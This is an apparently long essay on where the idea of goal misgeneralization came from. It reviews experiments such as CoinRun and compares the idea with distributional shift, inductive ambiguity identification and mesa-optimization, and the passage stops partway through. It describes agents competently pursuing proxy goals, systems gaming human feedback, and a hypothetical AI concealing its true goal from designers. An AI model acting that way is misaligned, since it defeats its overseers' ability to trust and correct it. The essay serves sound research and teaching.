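# Where goal misgeneralization came from: distributional shift, inductive ambiguity, mesa-optimization, or a new problem

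## What goal misgeneralization is, and what it would mean for it to have ancestors

Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI system learns from correct feedback and performs well in training, but then competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend when it meets a new situation. Two teams of researchers demonstrated this failure in papers that appeared in 2021 and 2022. Both teams worked on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. People in that field had been describing similar-looking problems since at least 2016, and some of those problems look like ancestors of goal misgeneralization. Whether any of them is one depends on what the experiments found and on what "ancestor" means, which is harder to settle.

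### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, in which the system (the "agent") tries actions, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the attempt, and no reward for anything else. This feedback was correct, because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin.

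A program generates new CoinRun levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. This agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The training distribution is the range of situations that training covers and how often each comes up. In this case, the obstacles and enemies varied widely, but the coin's position did not. For the test, the researchers changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random reachable spot. A distributional shift is a difference like this between the situations in training and those in use.

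The agent still handled the obstacles and enemies skilfully and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same behavior, so no reward the agent received could favor one over the other. "Go right" is a proxy goal, which means it matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger as one of policies (trained agents' rules for choosing actions) that behave "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal" once they are in use. The "as if" is important because Langosco and colleagues observed the agent's behavior, not an instruction to "go right" inside the network. The behavior looked like the skilled pursuit of some goal, and they argued that a plausible candidate for that goal exists. They admit that other candidates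 could fit. Heading for the tall wall at the end would explain the same runs, though a further test with a wall that the agent could pass through favored "go right."

Going right and getting the coin fit the training data equally well, so the agent learned to go right because of its learning method's inductive bias. Every learning method has such a bias, a tendency to settle on some of the rules that fit its data and pass over others. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce real skill, because otherwise the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail in a new level. There must also be a proxy that is correlated with the intended goal in training and diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost any real task calls for varied training and complicated environments are full of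 proxies, so which goal the agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias.

The researchers expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or when it is "denser," meaning that it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. They borrow the example of evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans who tend to care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

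Saying that the agent ignored the coin is fair but slightly exaggerated. An agent that could not see the coin would still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers made the coin invisible to measure how often this would happen. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin apparently still had a slight influence on its behavior. The failure also became much rarer once even a few training levels had the coin somewhere else.

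### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues built three more environments, each meant to bring out a different kind of proxy. In a maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the top right corner. This closely resembles CoinRun, except that the proxy is a place rather than a direction.

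In the other maze, the goal's position was random during training, and the agent earned the reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test, a yellow gem and a red line replaced the yellow line, so the agent could follow either color or shape. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only way to the gem ran through the red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

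The result is neat, but it is the least convincing of the set as an example of a *wrong* goal, because nothing in the training reward makes the red line the right answer. Langosco and colleagues say that this is goal misgeneralization if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. If they meant yellow things, the same 89% would count as success. The maze does clearly show an inductive bias deciding between goals that the training data didn't distinguish.

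In the keys-and-chests game, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for reward even in training. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key, but the keys themselves earn nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and collecting every one in sight was a good way to play. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. This detour delayed the last reward, and the training objective counts later rewards for less. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of its inventory, while a chest stood unopened.

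In each of these set-ups, the behavior was consistent across several training runs from different random starting points. But the set-ups were all arcade-style games, and the agents all learned by the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so someone could reasonably have wondered whether the failure was a quirk of that algorithm.

### A bad partner, a felled forest and "What's 6?"

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems. One of their main examples arose by accident from earlier research on cultural transmission, where an agent picks up a skill from another that already has it. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the correct order. During training, it was accompanied by an "expert" partner that always took the correct order. Following the partner earned reward, so the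 agent learned to follow. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and was penalized repeatedly.

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a plain-language account for DeepMind's website, that the agent could observe the negative reward as it arrived. It had the evidence it needed to abandon the partner, but its behavior did not change. In one respect this is a stronger example than CoinRun, because the agent received a sign of its error at every wrong sphere, whereas the CoinRun agent received none during a test level.

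The tree-chopping example takes place in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. The agent earns reward for chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more are left standing, so the best long-run policy is to chop at a sustainable pace. Training never stops, and nobody resets the environment. At first the agent chops badly, so the forest survives and chopping faster brings more reward. As the agent improves, it eventually chops as fast as it can and drives the trees extinct. In the researchers' version, the trees come back after a while and the agent recovers. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by some of the same researchers on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), adds that the agent could never recover in a slightly altered world where extinct trees stay extinct.

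Leaving out a separate test phase was deliberate. People sometimes suggest that goal misgeneralization would go away if a system kept learning while in use. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* replies that whenever a system acts, one can count everything it has experienced so far as training and the present moment as the test. New feedback may come too late if the action was irreversible.

One strange example involves no rewards. Gopher is a large language model, a system that produces text by continuing the text it is given. The researchers wanted it to work out simple sums such as x + y − 3, asking the user for the value of any unknown before giving the answer. They used few-shot learning, which means putting a few worked examples into the model's input. Here there were ten, each with exactly two unknowns. They then gave Gopher sums with zero, one or three unknowns. It handled sums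 with one or three correctly, but when there were none, it still asked the user a question before answering, along the lines of "What's 6?" All ten worked examples had included questions before the answer.

In another gridworld from the same paper, an agent trains on short episodes in which it has to collect shields against monsters. In longer episodes it should switch to collecting apples, but it keeps collecting shields.

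*More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes how much adjustment the examples took. The partner-following agent needed none, and the Gopher example worked right away. The monster gridworld needed a fair amount. At one stage the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The tree gridworld began as a variant of the monster gridworld in which the agent typically failed to learn even to collect shields, and it worked only after the researchers removed them. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. For instance, the researchers had guessed that a language model used to summarizing news might invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall the model seemed to be doing odd things without a clear goal.

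The demonstrations establish that goal misgeneralization can happen under quite different ways of learning. They are poor evidence about how common it is, since researchers designed most of them to produce it. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers said they would welcome work on how likely the failure is in practice, and some of that work now exists. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tried in more than 250 new environments, and examines whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment. The coin has become the standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the problem to policymakers.

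### Two failures that look similar

When a system performs badly in a new situation, the usual explanation is capability misgeneralization, which means the system has become incompetent. It gets stuck, acts at random, or walks into an enemy. Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both this failure and goal misgeneralization in the same agent. When they replaced its expert partner with an anti-expert, the agent competently followed the new partner to the wrong spheres. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. The reward was poor in both cases, so reward alone would not distinguish the two failures.

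The difference affects how one should respond. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of an action and one that rates how good that outcome would be. Better predictions should make the system more competent. But if the ratings are biased, better predictions make things worse, because the system plans more skilfully toward the wrong outcome. Measures that usually help with generalization could therefore be useless against goal misgeneralization, or even harmful.

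The danger also differs. An incompetent system causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Their argument is about possible future systems, and an agent that hoards keys in a maze is only modest evidence for it.

The other problem that can look like goal misgeneralization is a badly specified reward. The designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to do it, which researchers call specification gaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems got better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but not at producing correct answers.

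One can usually tell reward gaming from goal misgeneralization by scoring the unwanted behavior with the training reward. A system that games its reward scores well, while the CoinRun agent that reaches the end of a level without collecting the coin scores zero. Correcting the reward would fix the first system, but the reward in CoinRun was already correct.

Real cases can be less clear. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would still advise a user on the best ways to rob a grocery store. That looks like a competent system doing something its raters would have marked down. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have scored such an answer highly. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that the people who built InstructGPT, when asked, guessed that some raters would have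 scored the answers high and others low. The post's test is whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the advice is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming. Nobody can now find out which it was. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls the example speculative, which seems right. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* predicts that such cases will get harder to classify as systems become more complicated.

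The underlying worry is about systems much more capable than these. Shah and colleagues ask the reader to imagine two such systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that pursues something else but is smart enough to know that its designers would penalize it for revealing this. Both behave as intended in training. Even a fully correct reward gives both the same score, so it cannot determine which one the designers get.

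### Four answers

Each of the following would explain where the results of 2021 and 2022 came from.

1. They descend from the problem of robustness to distributional shift, which Amodei and colleagues put on a list of research problems in AI safety in 2016, and which concerns systems that perform badly when the situations they meet differ from those they trained on.
2. They descend from inductive ambiguity identification, a problem that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, posed in the same year: how to make a learning system notice cases whose correct answer its training data leave undetermined.
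3. They descend from the account of mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly a different objective from the one its designers trained it on.
4. They stated a new problem, and people matched it to the older ones afterwards.

These answers can be compatible. "Descend from" and "came from" can mean at least three things, so two people who give different answers may just be using the words differently.

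### Three things "came from" can mean

One meaning is historical descent, where the earlier work prompted or shaped the later work. A well-documented example comes from the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N measurements into its component frequencies in roughly N log N steps, where the obvious method needs N². It became famous through a paper that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965. In *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, Cooley (1987) recalls receiving a letter soon afterwards from Philip Rudnick of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, who had already programmed a version of the algorithm using a method that Danielson and Lanczos had published in 1942. Rudnick's program counts as a descendant of the 1942 work because he had read that work, built on it and could name it as his source.

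Logical containment is a relation between the problems themselves: one is a special case of the other, whether or not anyone involved knew it. School geometry has an example. For a triangle with sides a, b and c, and an angle γ opposite side c, the law of cosines holds that

$$c^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\gamma.$$

When γ is a right angle, cos γ is zero, so the last term of the law of cosines vanishes, leaving Pythagoras's theorem. The theorem is thus a special case of the law, but it did not historically come from the law. A special case can be known before the general result, and people knew the theorem long before anyone had the general formula.

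In later mapping, someone attaches an older name to newer work, or a newer name to older work. The fast Fourier transform is again an example. Many people thought the 1965 algorithm was new. Some years later, the historian of computing Herman Goldstine directed Cooley to a text by Carl Friedrich Gauss, the German mathematician who died in 1855, that contained the essentials of the method. Heideman, Johnson and Burrus (1984), in *Gauss and the history of the fast Fourier transform*, found that one writer had pointed out Gauss's algorithm as early as 1904, but hardly anybody had noticed. What Gauss had can accurately be called a fast Fourier transform, but Cooley did not get it from him. By his own account, Cooley got it from Tukey, through notes that the physicist Richard Garwin had taken at a meeting of President Kennedy's scientific advisers.

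### What would count as evidence

An idea can closely resemble a later one without being its ancestor. In *Letter no. 2766*, which the *Gardeners' Chronicle* printed in April 1860, Darwin acknowledged that Patrick Matthew had anticipated his explanation of the origin of species by many years, in the appendix to an 1831 book on naval timber. Darwin had not known the book. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the history of science records thousands of similar discoveries by people working independently.

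Claims of descent therefore need evidence of contact, such as citations, acknowledgments, letters, early drafts, or people who worked on both projects. The historian Quentin Skinner has proposed a stricter test, in which anyone claiming influence must show that the later author knew the earlier one's work and could not have found the idea elsewhere or developed it alone. Few claims would meet the second condition, and it may be nearly impossible to meet in a small field where everybody reads the same websites. It is still a useful warning against inferring too much from evidence that the later author knew the earlier work.

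A citation can mislead about where an idea came from unless the reader checks what the later author cites the earlier one for. Cooley made this mistake in an early history of the algorithm, where he wrote that Lanczos had taken its central trick, a way of doubling the size of a calculation for little more than double the labor, from the German mathematician Carl Runge. Lanczos did cite Runge, and a 1924 book that Runge co-wrote does contain the trick. But when Cooley reread the 1942 paper, he saw that Lanczos had credited Runge with a different shortcut, based on the symmetries of sines and cosines. Lanczos had apparently found the doubling trick himself.

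Whether an older problem contains goal misgeneralization depends on their definitions, so letters and acknowledgments are not evidence either way. The older problem contains it if every possible case of goal misgeneralization also meets the older definition, and a single clear counterexample is enough to show that it does not. Some containment claims are true but uninformative because the older problem is too broad, as with "machines making mistakes". A containment claim is informative to the extent that the older problem comes with something useful, such as a method that also works on goal misgeneralization.

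The evidence for a later mapping is who first connected the two pieces of work, and when. A connection that appears in the later paper's first draft may have guided the research, but one that appears only in a survey some years later cannot have. Related-work sections are harder to interpret, because researchers often write them at the end, sometimes because a reviewer asked. A search for "goal misgeneralization" also misses part of the record, because Langosco and colleagues used a different name for the failure in 2021.

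Skinner gave a related warning in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). He argued that historians who expect to find a familiar doctrine in an old text tend to find it, and end up describing what authors did in ways those authors could not have recognized. By that standard, nobody in 2016 "proposed a solution to goal misgeneralization," though somebody may well have proposed something that helps with it.

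A mapping can also be correct even if it is made late, as it was with Gauss. Showing that someone drew a connection only after the fact therefore counts heavily against descent, but it does not count against containment at all.

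## The case for descent from the 2016 problem of distributional shift

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior. They wanted problems that researchers could study in the machine learning systems of the time rather than in imagined superintelligent ones. The fifth, "Robustness to Distributional Change," is about systems that meet situations unlike those in their training.

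"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by where things went wrong. Designers may write down the wrong objective, or they may know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. A system may also behave badly despite a correct objective because its training data were insufficient or poorly chosen. Distributional shift belongs to this last group. Goal misgeneralization seems to belong there too, since the reward in CoinRun was correct and the trouble came from training levels that always put the coin in the same place.

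### What Amodei and colleagues asked for

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" introduces distributional shift with a human example. Someone who looks after children for the first time will make mistakes, but a sensible person recognizes their own inexperience. Machine learning systems often fail to detect when a situation differs from their training. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and can still be highly confident in its wrong transcriptions, which some of the paper's authors had seen happen.

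"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. A robot that learned its job on factory floors might use harsh materials that would do a lot of harm in an office. If the office contained pets, which the robot had never seen, it might try to wash them with soap. The paper also describes an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power.

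Amodei and colleagues formalize the problem as a model that trains on one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on another, p\*. The designers usually have plenty of labeled data (examples with correct answers) from p₀ and little or none from p\*. Amodei and colleagues want the model to perform well on p\* most of the time, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. This second aim is close to inductive ambiguity identification, and MIRI described the two problems as the same.

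### How they hoped to get there

One family of approaches starts from the covariate-shift assumption. If x is an input and y is the right output for it, the assumption is that the mix of inputs may change but the relation between inputs and outputs does not:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x).$$

Designers can then use importance weighting, which multiplies the contribution of each training example by

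$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Inputs that are common in use but rare in training get more weight. Designers can use the weighted training examples to estimate how well the model will do on p\* and to retrain it. But the estimate has very large or even infinite variance unless p₀ and p\* are close. Amodei and colleagues also worry that nobody can test the assumption without knowing the correct outputs for the new inputs, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

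Another option is to use a family of models broad enough to contain the true rule. A single model is then best under both distributions, and the designers only need enough data to find it. But the true rule is often more complicated than any model in the family people choose.

Partially specified models ask for less. In the paper's example, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise,

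$$y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + v,$$

and the only assumption about the noise v is that it averages zero for every x. That is enough to identify the weights w\*, which minimize the squared error even if the distribution of x changes. A related method estimates a model's error rate from unlabeled test data. It could work even where the model has no hope of answering correctly, because it would only have to report that the error is large.

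Designers can also train on several distributions, in the hope that a model that performs well on all of them will perform well on a new one. One of the paper's authors had found that this worked in speech recognition. Once a system detects an unfamiliar situation, it can ask a human, although it may not know what to ask and there may be no time. An agent might instead gather information itself, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room.

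### Why goal misgeneralization looks like a special case

The best evidence that goal misgeneralization is part of the 2016 problem is that both teams who demonstrated it described it that way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues call it a subproblem of robustness and refer to the 2016 paper's section on distributional shift. They count every case in which a model behaves poorly, even at random, as a robustness problem. Goal misgeneralization covers the cases in which the behavior stays coherent.

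Langosco and colleagues go further by including distributional shift in their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that some aspect of the environment has changed since training.

Later surveys also connect goal misgeneralization to distributional shift. *AI Alignment* (2023) lists it as one of two challenges that arise from distribution shift. The other is that a system's own behavior can change the data it later encounters. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls distributional shift the "underlying mechanism," which is too strong. A shift exposes the wrong goal, but the agent learned that goal earlier because of its inductive bias. The same review found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, even though such shifts are common.

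The tree-chopping agent also fits the 2016 problem, though it seems the least likely of the demonstrations to do so because it never had a separate test phase. As the agent became more skilled, it thinned the forest, so it kept meeting new situations. Amodei and colleagues mention that one could also state their problem for systems that learn continually while the distribution drifts.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes the relation. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall well short on the true goal. In its problem setting, distinguishing levels make up a small share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of the levels in use. This is the 2016 shift from p₀ to p\* with a pair of goals added.

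Treating goal misgeneralization as a kind of distributional shift is also somewhat useful in practice, because some of the methods proposed for distributional shift carry over. In CoinRun, training on several distributions means moving the coin during training, and *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests CoinRun agents that can ask for help. Importance weighting, the first method that Amodei and colleagues describe, carries over less well.

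### The coin as a covariate shift

Suppose a CoinRun level has ten places where the coin could be. In training the coin is always at the right end, so p₀ gives that position a probability of 1. In use it is equally likely to be in any of the ten, so p\* gives each a probability of 0.1. Amodei and colleagues stated the covariate-shift assumption for prediction tasks, but it is easy to adapt to CoinRun by letting x be a level and y be what earns a reward in it. Touching the coin earns 10 wherever the coin is, so the reward rule is the same in training and in use, and the assumption holds.

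The weight for the right end is 0.1/1 = 0.1. For each of the other nine positions it is 0.1/0, which is undefined, and there are no training levels for those weights to apply to. Every training level therefore gets the same weight of 0.1, and multiplying all the scores by the same number can't change which policy looks best.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that importance weighting is "inapplicable without modification" unless training gives at least some minimum probability to every input that can come up in use. That condition fails here. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) supplies a modification, but it relies on validation examples from outside the training range, which designers may not have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers proofs that a learner can fail to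 adapt even when the covariate-shift assumption holds.

Now suppose that the designers place 2% of the training coins at random over the ten positions. Each of the nine other positions gets a probability of 0.002, and the right end gets 0.982. The weights become

$$\frac{0.1}{0.002} = 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.982} \approx 0.10.$$

The table compares two policies under both kinds of training. It assumes that each policy always survives the level and that going right collects the coin only when the coin is at the right end.

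| Training levels | Policy | Average reward in training | Weighted estimate of reward in use | True average reward in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right end | Go right | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin always at the right end | Get the coin | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2% of coins placed at random | Go right | 9.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% of coins placed at random | Get the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Weighting leaves the two policies tied in the original training set-up, but separates them completely if 2% of the coins are placed at random. Out of 100,000 levels, about 1,800 would then have the coin away from the right end, and these would carry 90% of the total weight. The estimate would be only about as precise as one from 2,200 unweighted levels, by the usual formula for weighted samples (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

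Without weighting, going right scores 9.82 out of a possible 10, so training only weakly penalizes it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise with a theorem. Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theorem assumes that training accepts any policy whose score is within some margin of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than that margin, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy after deployment. Here the share is 1.8%. The theorem shows only that the failure is possible, and Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped a great deal without any weighting.

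Large neural networks also may not respond to importance weights at all. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affect a network early in training, but the effect later fades if the network can classify all its training data correctly. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the fading to the usual formulas for scoring errors and restored the effect with a different one. Both results are about classifiers, so they may not apply to a game-playing agent.

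The 2% example is also a problem for the containment claim. If the designers use the agent on exactly the mix of levels it trained on, there is no distributional shift, but an agent that goes right will still play skilfully and miss the coin in 1.8% of levels, despite correct feedback. Langosco and colleagues' definition excludes this case. Shah and colleagues write that they "primarily" consider shifted test data, so their definition may include it. One could save the containment claim by treating those 1.8% of levels as a separate test distribution. But then any rare case would count as a distributional shift, and the claim would be true but uninformative, like calling the problem "machines making mistakes".

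### A mistaken belief or a wrong goal

The main objection to this line of descent is that Amodei and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, never distinguish a system that has lost its competence from one that has kept it and pursues the wrong goal. In their account of failure, an agent whose perception or heuristic reasoning was not trained on the right distribution "may badly misunderstand its situation." Their speech recognizer is overconfident, and their power-grid agent misperceives the demand for power.

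Amodei and colleagues mention only that the robot that washes a pet had never seen one before, so its error could be one of perception or of goal. It may have mistaken the dog for a dirty piece of furniture, or it may have recognized the dog and washed it competently because it had learned to wash whatever is dirty.

A defender can reply that a general problem need not list its cases, just as a law against theft covers stolen bicycles without mentioning them. The 2016 aims concern performance on p\*, and an agent that runs past the coin performs badly on p\* whatever the reason. This is a good argument that the 2016 problem includes goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't show that the later idea came from the earlier one.

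Amodei and colleagues' classification of the problem also raises a difficulty. They place it among accidents where the objective is correct and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. That description fits a system that pursues the right goal but is misinformed, but it doesn't obviously fit the CoinRun agent, because information about where the coin is won't help an agent that isn't trying to get it. Shah and colleagues' imaginary system that hides its real goal is the extreme case, since it knows exactly what its designers want. It would even know that it was performing badly by their standards, as Amodei and colleagues want a system to, but would have no reason to slow down or call for help.

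Stretching "perfect beliefs" to include beliefs about what the designers want assumes that the system would act on those beliefs, which is in doubt. So the formal statement in terms of p₀ and p\* covers goal misgeneralization, but the explanation that Amodei and colleagues gave for such accidents leaves out at least some of it.

### The lava test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind, turned several of the 2016 problems into small experiments. In the one for distributional shift, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. It trains on a single layout, with a bridge over the lava, and is tested on layouts where the bridge is one square higher or lower.

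The researchers trained two reinforcement learning algorithms that were then close to the state of the art, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. On the test layouts, the average returns (total rewards per attempt) were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. The agents behaved erratically, with some running straight at the lava and others bumping into the same wall for the whole attempt.

Bumping into a wall is plainly capability misgeneralization. Running into the lava is less clear, because an agent that keeps to its old route will do that if the bridge has moved, and one could say it is competently pursuing the goal "follow the route." In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (2017), a summary of the work for DeepMind's website, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau write that the agent "can't generalise," which seems the better description. Langosco and colleagues count a memorized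 route as a failure of capability. The gridworld researchers deliberately avoided the varied training that discourages memorizing, because many lava layouts would have made the test too easy, so their experiment was almost certain to produce incompetence.

Their suggested solutions fit this reading. An agent could sense the lava and steer around it, or it could choose the route that keeps it farthest from the lava. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) later trained agents on a range of small lava grids and counted touching the lava as a catastrophe, but running out of time as an acceptable failure. This sorts failures by harm, and an agent could reach either outcome with or without a wrong goal. Researchers still use the 2017 gridworlds to study the same question about distributional shift. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement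 Learning* (2025), for example, tests a "shield" that overrides unsafe actions.

The gridworlds paper's short passage on priorities is more revealing than its lava results. Leike and his colleagues class a problem as one of robustness when the reward matches what the designers want, which makes goal misgeneralization a robustness problem. But they argue that any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent would collect more reward. They conclude that faulty rewards seem more urgent to work on. An agent that has learned to go right has no such incentive, since collecting more coins doesn't further its goal. Their argument therefore overlooks a problem that their definition includes, which suggests that in 2017 some of the people working most directly on the 2016 problem did not have this failure in mind.

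### Where goals appear in later work on shift

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) surveys how particular kinds of distribution shift relate to particular safety problems. It looks for two types of link. Sometimes methods for handling a shift also help with a safety problem, and sometimes the definitions of the two match closely enough that methods for either can be used on the other. The survey covers goals only in a short part on alignment, and its one sentence on goal misgeneralization reports the view that distribution shift causes it.

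The survey by Liu and colleagues surprisingly pairs covariate shift with the problem of choosing a small part of a dataset to train on, which could let researchers with little computing power study advanced models. It discusses goals under spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Its standard example is a classifier that learns to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them and then mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird.

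This fits the coin example much better. In the ten-position example, touching the coin brings a reward every time in both training and use, while reaching the right end does so every time in training but only one time in ten in use. The reward rule never changed, so the covariate-shift assumption holds for the level as a whole, but the link between reward and the right end did change. Covariate shift alone doesn't identify that change, so the survey's finer categories add something that the 2016 formula lacks.

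Liu and colleagues connect spurious correlation to the 2019 account of mesa-optimization. They treat predicting the answer from the whole input as the objective the designers trained for, and predicting it from the spurious feature as the objective the model learned. In their example, a driving agent trained where traffic jams happen only in daytime learns to associate jams with light and handles a jam at night badly. They made this comparison three years after the second of the two demonstration papers. It is also a loose comparison, because a mesa-optimizer searches for ways to achieve an objective, and a classifier that relies on water in the background need not do so.

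## The case for descent from inductive ambiguity identification

Amodei and colleagues said little about goals in their account of distributional shift. Researchers at MIRI had been working since 2014 on a problem that concerned goals from the start. They wanted machines to learn from examples what people value, and they worried that the examples could fit several different values equally well. A learner trained on such examples will eventually meet an inductive ambiguity, a case where rules that fit the training data equally well give different answers. MIRI wanted the learner to notice such cases and ask a person about them.

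If goal misgeneralization came from inductive ambiguity identification, the CoinRun agent faced an inductive ambiguity as soon as the coin moved and had no way to detect it.

### Happy people and animatronic copies

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lays out MIRI's research agenda, mostly on the theory of reasoning and decision-making. A short part near the end covers value learning. Writing a rule that identifies cats in images is hopelessly difficult, but a system can learn one from labeled pictures. Perhaps a system could learn to recognize good outcomes the same way.

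Suppose a training set correctly labels many observations of happy people as good and many observations of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may still be that human-shaped things displaying happiness are good, and a system that learned this rule might build animatronic figures that mimic happiness. Soares and Fallenstein therefore posed the technical problem of "ambiguity identification", which is to find the dimensions that the training data neglect, given the training set and a model of the world.

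Whether a smiling figure has a brain is one such dimension, since every smiling figure in the training set had one. They hoped for systems that could generate queries resembling the earlier examples but differing along the neglected dimension. In CoinRun, such a query would be a level with only the coin moved, which is the test Langosco and colleagues ran.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) took this further. Soares found it entirely plausible that someone would forget to include animatronic figures labeled as bad in the training set, because the point seems too obvious. Any training set neglects countless dimensions, most of which don't matter, so a system could also waste its questions. It might spend one week asking about wind patterns and the next about differences in elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after its programmers had lost interest. Soares suggested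 studying how people learn concepts from a few examples.

A learner can also ask about the right subject in an unhelpful way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed this problem on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Many existing methods let a learner ask about borderline cases to find exactly where a category ends. But if the learner has mistaken brightness for the category its users had in mind, it will show them meaningless pictures of medium brightness, and their answers will only help it separate bright from dim more exactly. It needs to notice instead that its examples fit more than one category.

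*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists inductive ambiguity identification first among eight research problems. The problem is how to train a system to detect cases that the training data leave "highly under-determined" and to notify people of them. Taylor and colleagues had strong guarantees in mind, such as that the system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

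### A parable about tanks

The 2015 and 2016 texts both explain the problem with a story about tanks. In Soares's version, someone photographs empty woods on a sunny day and woods with hidden tanks on a cloudy day. A classifier trained to tell them apart does extremely well on held-out pictures but badly on new ones, because it had learned to recognize brightness. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the US army wants to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and the Soviet tanks are the ones in sunshine.

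Both texts call the story a parable and credit it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. In that article, the network has to find tanks in the woods, but the weather is the reverse of Soares's version, with the tanks in sunshine.

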